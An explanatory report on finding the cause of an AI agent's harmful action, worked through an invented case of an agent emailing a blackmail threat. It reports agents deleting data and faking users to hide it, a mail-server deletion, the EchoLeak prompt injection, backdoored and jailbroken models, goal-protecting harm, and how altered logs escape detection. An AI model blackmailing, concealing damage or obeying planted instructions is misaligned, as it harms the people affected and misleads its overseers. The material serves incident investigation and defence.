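# Finding the cause of an AI agent's harmful action: hidden humans, jailbreaks, altered models and unprompted behaviour

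## The possible explanations for an agent's harmful action

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so the text it generates can send emails, delete files and make payments. Companies and individuals use agents to write code, sort mail, follow up on unpaid invoices and answer customers. When an agent does harm, reading its output is rarely enough to find out why, because quite different events can lead to the same output.

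Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, recounts how an investor built a product with a coding agent from the company Replit and gave it his limits in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and made up four thousand fake users to cover the damage. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies, describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server. On Huang's account nobody had asked the Replit agent to delete anything, whereas the other agent deleted the mail server because someone other than its owner had requested it. An owner who saw only the damage could not have told these two causes apart.

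### What shapes an agent's action

Several things affect each action, and different people control them. The most basic is the model's weights, the numbers set during training that turn input text into output text. The company that trains a model fixes them at release, but anyone with a copy can later change them by fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples. People fine-tune models for harmless reasons, such as improving the tone of customer emails, and also to stop them refusing requests. Models usually pick each next word at random, favouring the more probable ones, so the same input can lead to different outputs.

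The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and scheduling. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how a scaffold combines standing instructions, the user's message and tool results into one input, then converts the model's reply into the form a tool needs. The operator, the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent, chooses the scaffold but often hasn't written any of it. The operator also controls the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user message.

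In OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, much of the system prompt comes from plain text files. OpenClaw's documentation lists AGENTS.md for operating instructions, USER.md for a profile of the user and SOUL.md for the agent's character, limits and tone. A stored text like SOUL.md is called a persona file. According to the documentation's *System prompt* page, the safety reminders in the prompt are advisory and operators can disable them. A hook can swap SOUL.md for another persona as the files load, and a single session can run on a model other than the default. Helper agents that the main agent starts receive only AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md. So the model may not have received the persona file that is on the disk.

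A user is anyone who sends the agent messages during a session, and may be the operator or a stranger. Some turns start without a user. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes a periodic wake-up about every thirty minutes, as well as scheduled one-off tasks. Tool output is whatever comes back from searches, mailboxes and files, and the author of a web page or an email controls that part of the input. The agent writes its own memory, but from material that users and outsiders supplied, and the memory can lose information. Huang mentions a researcher at Meta who told her OpenClaw agent to suggest deletions from her mailbox and wait for her approval. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting emails in bulk.

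The last party is the provider, the company that hosts the model and logs calls to it under an account. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the evidence is split between these parties. The provider sees the model's inputs and outputs but not what the agent then did with them, while the recipient sees the email but not the calls to the model. The operator is best placed to see both, but may also be the one who caused the harm.

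### One message, seven explanations

In this invented case, a furniture maker runs an agent to settle disputes with suppliers. The agent reads a shared mailbox, searches the web, keeps notes between sessions and sends email without asking first. A purchasing clerk gives it tasks. One supplier has delivered hinges three weeks late, and its sales manager refuses a refund of €18,400. On a Tuesday night, the manager gets an email from the agent's address threatening to send her home address and the details of her sick leave to all her customers unless the refund arrives by Friday.

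The table lists seven possible explanations for that email. In the last column, "rerun" means running the episode many times from a restored state with one factor changed.

| Explanation | What must be true | Who would know | What would count most against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden human** | A person typed or rewrote the text and sent it from the agent's account | That person; whoever can see logins to the mailbox | A provider's log in which the model outputs the same words just before the email went out |
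| **User request** | The clerk, or someone with the clerk's access, asked for a threat, either plainly or with a jailbreak (text meant to make a model do what its safety training would have it refuse) | The user; the operator and provider, if they kept the session | A complete set of user messages, earlier sessions included, with no such request |
| **System prompt** | The standing instructions or the persona file called for threats or pushed hard towards them | The operator; anyone else who can edit the files | Reruns with a neutral prompt in which the threat comes as often as before |
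| **Prompt injection** | A third party planted instructions in an email, web page, file or note that the agent read | The third party; the operator, after a search of tool output and memory | A complete record of what the model read, with no planted instructions in it |
| **Jailbroken fine-tune** | The agent ran on a model whose refusals somebody had removed, by further training or by editing the weights | Whoever chose the model; whoever hosts it | Proof that the original model answered the call, from the provider's log or from weights that match the published ones |
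| **Malicious model** | The model's maker trained or altered it so that it would do harm, perhaps only when a particular trigger is present (a backdoor) | The maker, and possibly nobody else | Reruns in which unrelated models make the threat about as often |
| **Unprompted action** | An unmodified model made the threat, and no operator, user or third party asked for it | Nobody directly; investigators infer it from everyone else's records | A request for the threat anywhere in the model's input |

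The tests in the last column differ considerably in strength. A provider's log nearly settles whether a model generated the words, but a person can dictate a text to a model word for word, in which case the explanation changes from a hidden human to a user request. The test for a malicious model is weak, because finding that other models make the same threat shows that malice isn't needed to explain it but doesn't rule malice out. The case for unprompted action depends entirely on finding no evidence of another cause, so one deleted note in the agent's memory is enough to leave the question open.

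A user can get an agent to do something harmful by simply asking, without a jailbreak. *ANCHOR* (2026) sorts what command-line agents did after plain harmful requests that they failed to refuse. The inherently harmful acts alone fill 222 categories, including extracting sensitive data and writing scripts that generate fraudulent documents. An investigator who finds no jailbreak in the clerk's messages therefore can't yet rule out that the clerk asked for the harmful action.

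The line between a system prompt and an unprompted action needs care too. Suppose the furniture maker's operator wrote only that the firm will go under unless it recovers its money. Nobody asked for blackmail, yet the sentence may matter. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied choices of this sort, where a model can keep an assigned goal only by doing harm. They had one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, compare goals with goals and harms with harms, and from its answers they fitted a score *G* for the importance of each goal and a score *H* for the severity of each harm. Then they put goals and harms into conflict and measured the margin *D*, the log-odds by which the model favoured doing harm *j* over losing goal *i*:

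*D*<sub>ij</sub> ≈ α + β<sub>G</sub>*G*<sub>i</sub> + β<sub>H</sub>*H*<sub>j</sub>

This sum explained over half of the variation in conflicts that were not used to fit it. A more important goal made the model more likely to choose harm, whatever the harm was. The test covered one model answering short forced-choice questions, so the effect may differ in size for the furniture maker's agent. Still, the result suggests that an operator can make a threat more likely without mentioning threats. Such a case is better labelled unprompted action, since nobody asked for the harm, with a note that the prompt raised the stakes.

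### How the explanations combine

The seven explanations fall into layers, and one case can have an answer at every layer. Hidden human concerns who wrote the words. User request, system prompt and prompt injection concern the text the model was given. Jailbroken fine-tune and malicious model concern the weights. For example, a person who wants to ruin the sales manager can install a jailbroken fine-tune, write a persona file about a ruthless debt collector, and then type the request.

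Suppose reruns of a case with two of these layers give the following figures (also invented). The agent sends the threat in 60 runs out of 100 with both the hostile system prompt and the jailbroken fine-tune, in 2 with the hostile prompt and the original model, and in 3 with the fine-tune and a neutral prompt. Removing the fine-tune eliminates 58 of the 60 threats, and removing the hostile prompt eliminates 57. These contributions add up to 115, well over 60, because nearly all the threats required both layers, so there is no good way to say what share each one caused.

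Security researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, that let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant give away confidential data. Ezell and colleagues assign it a cause at each of their three levels: the scaffold did not filter the malicious text (a system factor), an attacker had put that text in the inbox (a contextual factor), and the model either failed to tell it from a trusted request or recognised that it was untrusted and complied anyway (a cognitive error). Public information was not enough to determine which of these two errors the model made.

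Some published lists of agent risks make this harder by mixing different kinds of category. *AgentDoG* (2026) criticises lists that treat prompt injection and unauthorised access as alternatives, because prompt injection is a source of risk and unauthorised access is a way the risk shows. Its successor from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), separately classifies where a risk entered, how the agent failed and what harm followed. The seven explanations all concern where the risk entered. *AgentDoG 1.5* gives each unsafe episode one primary label in each of its three classifications. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents that shares its main title with the mail-server study, likewise puts each attack into one class by its "decisive causal mechanism". One label per case is reasonable for a benchmark or a survey, but it can hide the finding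 in an investigation such as the 60-out-of-100 case, where no mechanism is decisive.

### Sorting by intent and sorting by component

Chocron and colleagues instead classify harm by whether the operator intended it. They divide unintentional harm by its source. The agent may misread its goal or adopt a harmful intermediate objective, as when a customer-retention agent discovers that guilt-laden messages reduce cancellations and escalates into harassment. The operator may give the agent an overbroad mandate or configure it incorrectly. The environment may contain prompt injections or other poisoned input. They divide intentional harm, which an operator deploys the agent to cause, by its target: systems, individuals (including blackmail), collectives, shared resources and other AI systems.

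This suits their protocol, which traces an agent to the account behind it, because malicious operators, unlike careless ones, will try to evade the trace. As a list of causes, it leaves gaps. The system prompt could belong in either category, since the same persona file could be a joke that went wrong or a deliberate attempt to cause harm. There is no separate category for a malicious user of an honest operator's agent, or for a backdoor that an honest operator installed unknowingly. Chocron and colleagues also include implementation faults such as endless retry loops, which the table above leaves out. A retry loop can send the sales manager forty copies of the threat, but something else has to produce the threat.

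An explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looks separately at the training data, the training goal, the architecture, the system around the model, and the context of inputs and outputs. Its account of DeepSeek R1 shows why this separation is useful. Users noticed that the model would not criticise China's ruling party, but the refusals disappeared when people ran the raw weights on their own machines. CSET concludes that a filtering layer around the model had produced them. Likewise, an investigator can use a test of the bare model to determine whether the weights caused a harmful output only if they know what the surrounding system added.

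CSET also stresses that the parts interact and that odd behaviour rarely has just one cause. But a list of parts leaves out people, so it doesn't cover hidden humans or distinguish a mistake in a system prompt from an attack through one. CSET gives the example of the period when xAI's chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, which it attributes to sabotage of the system prompt. Identifying the component helps an investigator know where to look, but they also need to know who changed the prompt and why to determine whether it was sabotage.

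### Cause and responsibility

Something is a cause of the threat if the threat would not have happened without it, which lawyers call a "but-for" cause. When a model samples its output, the test is how much less likely the threat would have been with a neutral prompt or the original weights. Responsibility depends on other things, such as who knew, who was in control and who had a duty to prevent the threat. Chocron and colleagues distinguish cause and responsibility when they discuss injected text, where the outside attacker is the proximate cause but the operator's account remains responsible for the session.

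In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants short stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, and asked for ratings from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 86.7 and the AI's at 47.4. Yet their ratings of how likely the loss would have been without the user, and without the AI, did not differ significantly. They saw the user and the AI as about equally necessary to the loss but blamed them very unequally, and these judgments are consistent with each other. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, participants blamed the AI more (73.7) than the user (49.7).

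In a version of that second story, they described the AI as two parts, a language model that plans and an agentic tool that executes. The user's behaviour was the same, but the user's rating as a cause fell from 50.9 to 25.0. Readers of an incident report may therefore see the person as less of a cause if the report divides the AI into more parts. These ratings are lay judgments of invented stories with the facts supplied, so they give no guidance on who deserves blame, but they are a reason to establish the cause before arguing about fault.

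Responsibility can also be unclear even when the cause is known. In an everyday example from *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a user tells an agent to organise project materials and send an update, and a confidential file reaches the wrong group. Reruns might show that a clearer instruction, a different plugin or tighter permissions would each have prevented the leak, but they cannot show who should have made the change. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that attackers can exploit this uncertainty by designing attacks that spread responsibility along the chain from developer to tool.

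In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) treat accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a body that can pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. This requires an identifiable actor who can give the explanation. They applied twenty diagnostic questions to OpenClaw and found 17 of their 20 conditions for unaccountability. Their evidence came partly from a case in which an agent had publicly attacked a software maintainer and was the only actor anyone could identify.

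### What follows from each explanation

The explanation determines what an episode can show about models. If a hidden human wrote the email to the sales manager, the episode is not evidence about models. If the clerk asked the model to write it, the episode is evidence of what the model will do on request. *SchemeArena* (2026), a test suite for scheming by agents, separately examines what agents do voluntarily (propensity) and what they can do when someone guides them (capability). A threat that a persona file called for belongs under capability. A harmful action by a jailbroken fine-tune is evidence about that fine-tune, but hardly any about the model it came from.

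Only unprompted action is direct evidence of what ordinary models tend to do, and even that evidence can mislead. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on how to investigate such cases, starts from the premise that behaviour alone does not establish misalignment, because confusion can produce the same act. It therefore uses further experiments to test for malign intent. People can also disagree about whether an act went against anyone's wishes. In one test in *Propensity Inference* (2026), a user orders the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the test checks whether the model refuses. The researchers judged four of their environments, including this one, ambiguous in this way and repeated the analysis without them.

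The remedies differ just as much. If a hidden human was responsible, the furniture maker has to close an account and perhaps call the police, and changing the model won't help. If a user requested the action, the remedy is to remove that user's access. A bad system prompt needs correcting, along with a check on who can edit it. After a prompt injection, the operator has to block the source and quarantine the agent's memory, because a planted note can affect the agent again in the next session. The firm has to stop using a jailbroken fine-tune. If the model itself is malicious, it has to be withdrawn everywhere, and everyone else who downloaded it needs a warning.

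An unprompted action is the only case where the company that trained the model is responsible for the main repair. CSET describes a milder precedent from April 2025, when a change in late-stage training made ChatGPT more sycophantic and OpenAI had to roll back the model and revise its training objective. Until a retrained model is available, operators can remove tools from the agent or require a person to approve emails before it sends them.

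Misidentifying the cause leads to the wrong remedy. If the furniture maker dismisses the clerk when the cause was a planted note that is still in the agent's memory, the agent may send the same email to the next supplier that delivers late.

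## Securing the records and tracing the operator

In the furniture maker's case, the sales manager, the mail service, the provider and the furniture maker itself hold the evidence on the morning after the threat. Some of their records last less than a day, so an investigator has to copy them before testing any of the seven explanations.

### Who can see what

| Party | Can see | Can't see |
|---|---|---|
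| **Affected person** (the sales manager) | The email, its headers and her own earlier replies | Whether a model wrote it, what the agent had read, whose account paid for the model |
| **Platform** (the mail service) | The account that sent the message, with login times and network addresses | The prompts and the calls to the model |
| **Operator** (the furniture maker) | Transcripts, settings, persona and memory files, tool results | The model's full reasoning, if the provider returns only a summary |
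| **Provider** | The input and output of each call, and the account behind it | What the scaffold did with the output, and who wrote the text that it passed in |

Unlike many victims, the sales manager recognises the sender. Chocron and colleagues go through the obvious ways to find an unknown operator, and none is sufficient. A network address leads at best to a hosting company. A platform can identify the account that sent a message, but that account may be a throwaway with no visible link to the one that pays for the model. Response times and vocabulary can show that an agent is at work, but not whose it is. Providers can't search their logs for an unspecified agent, and a court order has to name a provider and roughly identify a session. A provider may also fail to notice what its own agents are doing. The model-hosting company Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion in July 2026, and OpenAI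 says that four days later it traced the intrusion to its own agents.

Even when the operator is known, one party's records are rarely enough to establish the cause. Suppose the furniture maker produces a transcript in which the model reads a web page with planted instructions and then writes the threat. That would point to prompt injection, but the firm controls the file and benefits from that conclusion. The provider can confirm that the model received the instructions and output the threat, but not that the instructions came from a web page, because the firm's scaffold assembles the input and can present any text as a web page. To check the source, the investigator needs a copy of the page from the site's owner or a web archive. They also need the email as the mail service delivered it, in case someone edited the model's draft before it was sent.

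Ezell and colleagues sort the information that investigators need into activity logs, system documentation and access, and tool information. Because some of it is sensitive, such as user prompts and the documentation of proprietary models, they give developers and operators two options. The first is to add the information to an incident report. The second is to keep it and make it available to investigators on request, which only works if somebody asks before the records expire.

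### What an agent leaves on a disk

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, worked out which traces OpenClaw leaves on the machine that runs it. They read the source code to learn where the program stores its data, then installed a version from February 2026 on a virtual machine. They performed one action at a time, such as sending a message, adding a calendar event or starting a subagent, and saved an image of the whole disk after each. Software compared each image with the previous one and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared, or changed its name, content or timestamps. They filtered out the operating system's background activity and checked the remaining files against what they had typed in.

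The researchers knew which action separated any two images, so they could match traces to actions. An investigator who arrives after an incident can't match them this way, but can use the resulting catalogue to find and interpret the same files.

Most of the data is in a hidden folder called .openclaw. The session transcripts, the most detailed record, contain the messages, any reasoning the provider returned, and each tool call with its arguments and result. Messages from Telegram also include the sender's name, handle and numerical ID. If the model changes mid-session, OpenClaw writes a model-change event into the transcript. The histories of scheduled jobs include runs that started without a preceding user message. Backups of the configuration file carry the date of the last change, so the latest backup from before an incident probably shows which model and permissions were in force.

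These records disappear at very different speeds. In the version that Gruber and Hilgert studied, OpenClaw deletes runtime logs once they are 24 hours old. It does this at startup, so an operator who restarts the agent after an incident may accidentally destroy evidence. OpenClaw has since moved its transcripts into a database, and its *Store maintenance and retention* gives newer time limits for transcripts and scheduled jobs. The table lists the records roughly in the order an investigator should copy them.

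| Record | What it can show | How long it lasts by default |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of subagent runs | Which subagent started, for which task, and when | 60 minutes, or only until the task ends |
| Runtime logs | When each tool call started and ended; sometimes which tools the model had | 24 hours |
| Persona, memory and user-profile files | The nearest thing on disk to what the model read | No limit, but the agent or a person can overwrite them at any moment |
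| Separate sessions for scheduled runs | What the agent did when no user was present | 24 hours |
| History of scheduled jobs | When each job ran and how it ended | 7 days |
| Ordinary session transcripts | Messages, reasoning and tool calls | 30 days, after which OpenClaw may archive them |
| Configuration file and its backups | Model, channels and permissions over time | No stated limit |

Operators can change most of these limits, but the defaults make it harder to investigate a possible unprompted action. After 30 days, OpenClaw archives ordinary conversations but deletes sessions from periodic wake-ups and subagents, which it treats as disposable. The agent was most likely to act without a user in those deleted sessions. Deliberate deletion is less of a problem because OpenClaw keeps a compressed copy of the session with no age limit, although it removes the oldest copies if the agent's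 data exceeds 10 gigabytes.

The investigator also has to find the machine that holds the records. According to OpenClaw's documentation, an agent in remote mode keeps its database on the remote host, so the purchasing clerk's laptop may contain no current records, even though she uses it to talk to the agent every day. A sensible order is to copy the logs and memory files from the host, image its disk, and only then restart anything. Meanwhile, someone should ask the provider to preserve its logs.

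An investigation can continue when logs are missing. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports controlled experiments that, without conventional logs, recovered some but not all of the information relevant to responsibility.

### Sorting the traces and grading the action

Gruber and Hilgert divide the traces into five groups, which an investigator can use as a checklist:

- **Reasoning and cognition:** the recorded reasoning and any change of model.
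- **Identity and configuration:** settings, persona files, credentials and permissions.
- **Knowledge and recall:** memory notes and what the agent has learned about its user.
- **Communication:** messages, channels and attachments.
- **Actions and effects:** tool calls, scheduled runs and work handed to subagents.

They tried these groups on published lists of traces from two other systems, the ChatGPT mobile app and Microsoft's agent framework AutoGen. Every AI-specific trace fitted into a group, but the groups for reasoning and actions were empty for AutoGen. The earlier investigators had used traditional disk, memory and network forensics and hadn't treated reasoning or structured tool calls as evidence. AutoGen had also dropped its runtime logging. Without a checklist like these groups, an investigator could easily overlook the records that best distinguish a user's request from an agent's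 own decision.

The next step is to trace each important action back through the transcript to what triggered it, such as a message, a memory note, a scheduled job or the model's earlier reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert then give the action one of four grades. If the clerk told the agent to threaten to reveal the manager's sick leave, the threat was *directly instructed*. If she told it to do whatever it takes to recover the €18,400, the threat was *derived from an ambiguous instruction*. If she asked only for a list of open disputes, the agent *initiated* the threat. If the transcript breaks off just before the email, for example, the threat is *indeterminate*.

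These grades compare the action with what the user asked for, so they do not replace the seven explanations. If a persona file or planted text called for the threat, anyone who looked only at the clerk's messages would think the agent had initiated it. A jailbroken fine-tune could receive any of the four grades. Scheduled jobs can also mislead, because no user message comes right before the run. A person may have set up the job weeks earlier, and the job's definition contains what they asked for.

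### Traps in the records

The most serious gap is that OpenClaw doesn't store the full input that it assembles for the model. The session data may list the files that went into the prompt, but sometimes only for the latest state. An investigator can recover some older versions from the transcript, which contains the contents of any file that the agent itself read or rewrote, but it doesn't record edits that a person made directly. If someone replaced SOUL.md on Tuesday and restored the old file on Wednesday, a changed timestamp might be the only trace on the disk. The provider's log would be far better evidence, because it contains the input itself.

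An instruction can also remain in the transcript after the model has stopped receiving it. In long sessions, OpenClaw sends the model a summary instead of the older parts of the conversation and marks the point in the transcript with a "compaction" entry. An investigator who finds the clerk's order never to contact suppliers at home should check whether a compaction came between that order and the threat.

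The recorded reasoning is often incomplete. Gruber and Hilgert note that the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return summaries of the reasoning, together with an encrypted version that investigators can't read. They found Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries informative, but they also cite research in which reasoning models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers. If a summary mentions an order from the clerk, investigators have good reason to look for that order. They still have to search the tool results for planted text, even if the summary doesn't mention any.

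The label "user" can also mislead, because in a subagent's transcript it may mark a task that the main agent wrote. An investigator who found an instruction there to bring up the manager's sick leave might blame the clerk, who never saw it. The main agent's transcript should contain the tool call that started the subagent and the text of the task, so comparing the two transcripts shows who wrote the instruction.

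Tool calls that appear in the runtime logs but not in the transcript suggest that someone has tampered with the transcript. Gruber and Hilgert released a program that looks for such mismatches, but it only works while the logs still exist. A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold for programming tasks, refuses any model reply that contains several tool calls, asks for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the refusal. For this or one other reason, its records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs in one set of tests, and nothing in them revealed a gap. SWE-agent had refused those calls, though, and an innocent explanation is less likely when the logs show that a missing call ran to completion.

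The same request can leave different traces. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited HEARTBEAT.md, a file of tasks for its periodic wake-ups. An empty list of scheduled jobs therefore doesn't prove that nobody asked for a recurring task. The transcript may also contain reasoning and tool activity that the chat window didn't show, so the clerk could be telling the truth if she says she didn't know what the agent was doing.

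The study covered one version of OpenClaw on one operating system and left out working memory, network traffic and companion devices. Its file locations are already partly out of date because of the move to a database. The traps should stay relevant for longer because they come from how agents work.

### Tracing an agent to an account

All of this requires access to the operator's machine. When an agent writes from an address that nobody recognises, the investigator first has to find the operator. Chocron and colleagues propose doing this with a distinctive marker, which they call a canary. It works as follows:

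1. An authorised investigator puts the marker in text that the agent will read, for example an invented case number in a reply to its email. If the agent runs on a hosted model, the marker ends up in the provider's logs under the operator's account.
2. The investigator notes when the agent read the text and asks each participating provider to search a narrow period around that time. The period has to allow for queues and differences between clocks.
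3. The provider searches its own logs and ranks the matching sessions. It can warn or suspend the account itself, or pass the result to the investigator. The investigator never sees unrelated customers' conversations.

When an agent can't be contacted directly, the investigator can leave markers that trigger an alert when read, placing them on pages or in files the agent is likely to visit. If the investigator guesses wrong about where the agent will go, the search will miss the agent but won't implicate anyone else.

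An exact string is the simplest marker, but ordinary processing can destroy it. Speech recognition may transcribe a case number wrongly, and an agent may summarise a page before passing it to the model. In tests on web pages, markers in visible text survived at least 60% of the time, even when a language model extracted the content. Many page-cleaning tools removed markers in hidden parts of the page. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use properties of meaning or style, such as an angry caller or a page that looks like a charity's website. Each property is common on its own, so they insert several and count a match only if a trained classifier finds enough of them in the same session.

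The table gives results for agents whose operators weren't trying to avoid being traced. The figures for chats and web pages come from an earlier round of tests than those for the hacking exercises.

| What the agent was doing | Marker | Marked sessions or pages found | False matches among unmarked ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting | One exact string | About 100% | About 0% |
| Chatting | At least 7 of 20 properties | About 100% | About 1% |
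| Reading web pages | At least 3 of 5 properties | Nearly 100% | None in about 7,000 pages |
| Solving website-hacking exercises | At least 5 of 7 properties | 100% | 3.8% |

The chats were synthetic, and Chocron and colleagues chose the classifier's setting for the hacking exercises after seeing how each setting performed. Results on real traffic could well be worse.

Even a low false-match rate can flag many innocent sessions. If 20,000 chats are active at a provider during the search period, a rate of 1% would produce about 200 false matches alongside the session the investigator wants. Searching for a second marker in a later exchange would reduce these to about two, if the false matches in the two searches were independent. The provider's staff should review the matched sessions, and nobody should suspend an account because of a match on one marker. A random case number largely avoids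 false matches, so it is the better choice whenever the agent is likely to pass it on unchanged.

The search looks computationally manageable. Chocron and colleagues timed searches for exact markers in collections of 2,000 to 13,000 documents, and the time grew in proportion to the number of documents. Searching the text in the tokenised form that providers already store was about twice as fast as searching it letter by letter. The test collections were small compared with a large provider's traffic, but a provider can divide the work among many machines and only has to search the sessions that were active during the search period, not its whole archive. Searching for properties of meaning also requires the provider to run the classifier and keep its inputs for a short time.

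The method may also help with messages that an agent has read. Chocron and colleagues allow any long passage in the agent's input to be used as an exact marker, if no other session in the search period contains it. An investigator could therefore use an email in which the sales manager refused the refund to find the session in which the agent read it, as long as the provider still has the log.

The protocol can't find sessions on models that operators run on their own hardware, because no provider has a log to search. It covers open models only when another company hosts them. A search that finds nothing may therefore mean that the operator hosts the model, that the provider didn't take part, or that a person wrote the messages. When the search does find a session, it identifies only an account, which the clerk, the firm's owner and a thief with a stolen access key could all have used. Investigators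 can then seek a court order for that specific session's logs, which contain what the model received.

### How far to trust what people hand over

Investigators often can't image a disk or get a court order, so they have to work with what people choose to provide. After an agent publicly attacked a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, the operator's own disclosures became an important source on how the agent was set up.

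Screenshots are the weakest material of this kind because anyone can edit an image or leave out the message that came before. Even a genuine screenshot of a chat may omit tool calls and reasoning that the chat window doesn't display. The original message on the platform, with its account and time, would corroborate what the screenshot shows, but the investigator needs the transcript or the provider's log to see what it leaves out. If the screenshot shows an email, the recipient's original with its headers is better evidence.

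Transcripts and settings files contain much more, but the operator's software wrote them and the operator could have changed them. Dai and colleagues tested whether readers can tell when records have been changed. They ran fourteen programming tasks on five scaffolds, then had three language models and a group of people read the records. The records helped the models identify the fault that the agent had been dealing with, which they did correctly in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the final code.

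The readers did much worse at spotting alterations. Dai and colleagues took 115 records and removed, rewrote or added one entry in a copy of each. They refined the changes until a strong model, comparing the original and the copy side by side, did no better than chance at picking out the altered one. The best reader flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another model flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. The human readers, judged by majority verdict, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

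The best reader judged 51% of altered copies and 95% of originals to be genuine. If an investigator initially put the chance of tampering at 50%, a verdict of "genuine" from this reader should lower it only to about 35%. This calculation applies to careful tampering, since clumsy tampering would be easier to detect.

A digital seal can show whether records were changed after they were written, but not whether they were true in the first place. One common type, a hash chain, links each entry to the previous one by a computed code, so that later changes break the chain. Dai and colleagues added one to the scaffold aider and, in 28 runs, made aider write false records as it ran. The seal was valid every time, because nobody had changed the records after aider wrote them. They also audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software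 that wrote it. *Auditable Agents* measured a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds for checking each action in advance and keeping a tamper-evident record of it. This guards against later editing, but somebody other than the operator has to keep the record for it to count against the operator's own account.

Dai and colleagues detected alterations to the scaffold's record by comparing it with a second record kept outside the scaffold. The second record covered what passed between the scaffold and the model, and the processes the scaffold ran. Anything only in the outside record was an omission, and anything only in the scaffold's record was a fabrication. With rules fixed in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. The provider's stored copies of the calls matched the outside record byte for byte.

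In most real cases nobody will have kept such a record, but the provider's log can replace the part about the model, and the mail service's records can replace the part about the agent's actions. If the furniture maker hands over a persona file that forbids threats, the investigator can check the provider's log to see whether that text was in the system prompt the provider received on Tuesday night.

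The agent's own account needs the most caution, partly because readers rely on it without noticing. When the three models in Dai and colleagues' tests cited evidence for their answers, between 31% and 59% of the cited passages were the agent's own words or didn't appear in the material. All three models overrated their evidence. Dai and colleagues also had aider insert a sentence that the model never wrote into 14 of its false records. One reader flagged all 14 when asked whether the record was faithful, but repeated the invented sentence as the agent's own report in every case when asked only what had happened.

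Another weakness of asking the agent afterwards why it threatened the manager is that the model generates a new answer and may no longer have the input that led to the threat. If it answers that the clerk ordered the threat, the investigator should look for the order in the messaging platform's records and in the provider's log from before the email went out.

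## Checking whether a human was acting behind the agent

Suppose the furniture maker tells the sales manager that its agent threatened her without anyone at the firm knowing. An operator has an obvious motive to blame the software, so an investigator should check whether and how a person was involved that night before looking at prompts or models.

### Three degrees of involvement

A person could have written the threat and sent it from the agent's mailbox, in which case the model contributed nothing. This is the hidden human case in the earlier table. If a person instead told the agent to make the threat and let the model choose the words, the explanation is a user request, or the system prompt if the order was in the standing instructions. If a person only approved a draft that the agent wrote unasked, or left the agent running and paid no attention, investigators have to look for the cause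 of the threat among the other explanations. Approval still matters for responsibility, and without it the email would have stayed a draft.

| What the person did | Records that support this | Records that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrote the text** and sent it as the agent | A login to the mailbox from someone's phone or browser at that moment; no matching output in the provider's log | The same words as model output in the provider's log, seconds before the email |
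| **Directed the agent** | A message, file edit or scheduled job that asks for the threat | A complete record of the model's input with no such request |
| **Approved a draft** | An approval between the draft and the email | Settings that let the agent send email without asking |
| **Ignored the agent** | No messages, approvals or logins for hours before and after | Any sign that someone opened the draft or steered the session |

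The furniture maker's agent sends email without asking first, so a person probably did not approve this one unless someone had changed that setting. The model and a person may also each have written part of the email. If the provider's log contains a polite reminder, and the delivered email has an extra paragraph about the manager's sick leave, something between the model and the mailbox added that paragraph. The most likely source is a person with access to the drafts.

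### What speed can rule out

Someone who sees only an agent's public output has much less evidence. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) calls this the agent attribution problem. It conjectures that for any post an agent makes on its own, some private instruction could have produced the same post. An operator can tell the agent to write about a certain topic, in a certain style, around a certain time. Readers can't see the instruction, so the content of a post can't prove that nobody gave one.

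*Behind the Prompt* makes an exception for very fast responses. If an agent responds to an event in less time than a person needs to write and send an instruction, nobody directed that response in real time. Suppose the manager's refusal reached the agent's mailbox at 23:14:05 and the agent sent the threat at 23:14:16. The clerk could not have read the refusal and typed an instruction in eleven seconds. But she could have told the agent that afternoon to threaten anyone who refused, or someone could have put that instruction in the persona file.

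A fast reply is also better evidence if it addresses specific points in the message it answers. Much of the research on this problem concerns Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network that opened in late January 2026, where people are supposed to post only through their AI agents. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues) measured a median response time of 16 seconds on the site. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found that 52.3% of first comments arrived within a minute of the post, but that comments shared very little vocabulary with the posts they answered. A person could write such generic comments in advance and have a script post them. It would be much harder to prepare an email that answers the manager's own arguments within eleven seconds.

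### Li's timing test

Moltbook became famous because its agents seemed to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and declaring humanity obsolete. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to investigate whether people had prompted the agents to do this.

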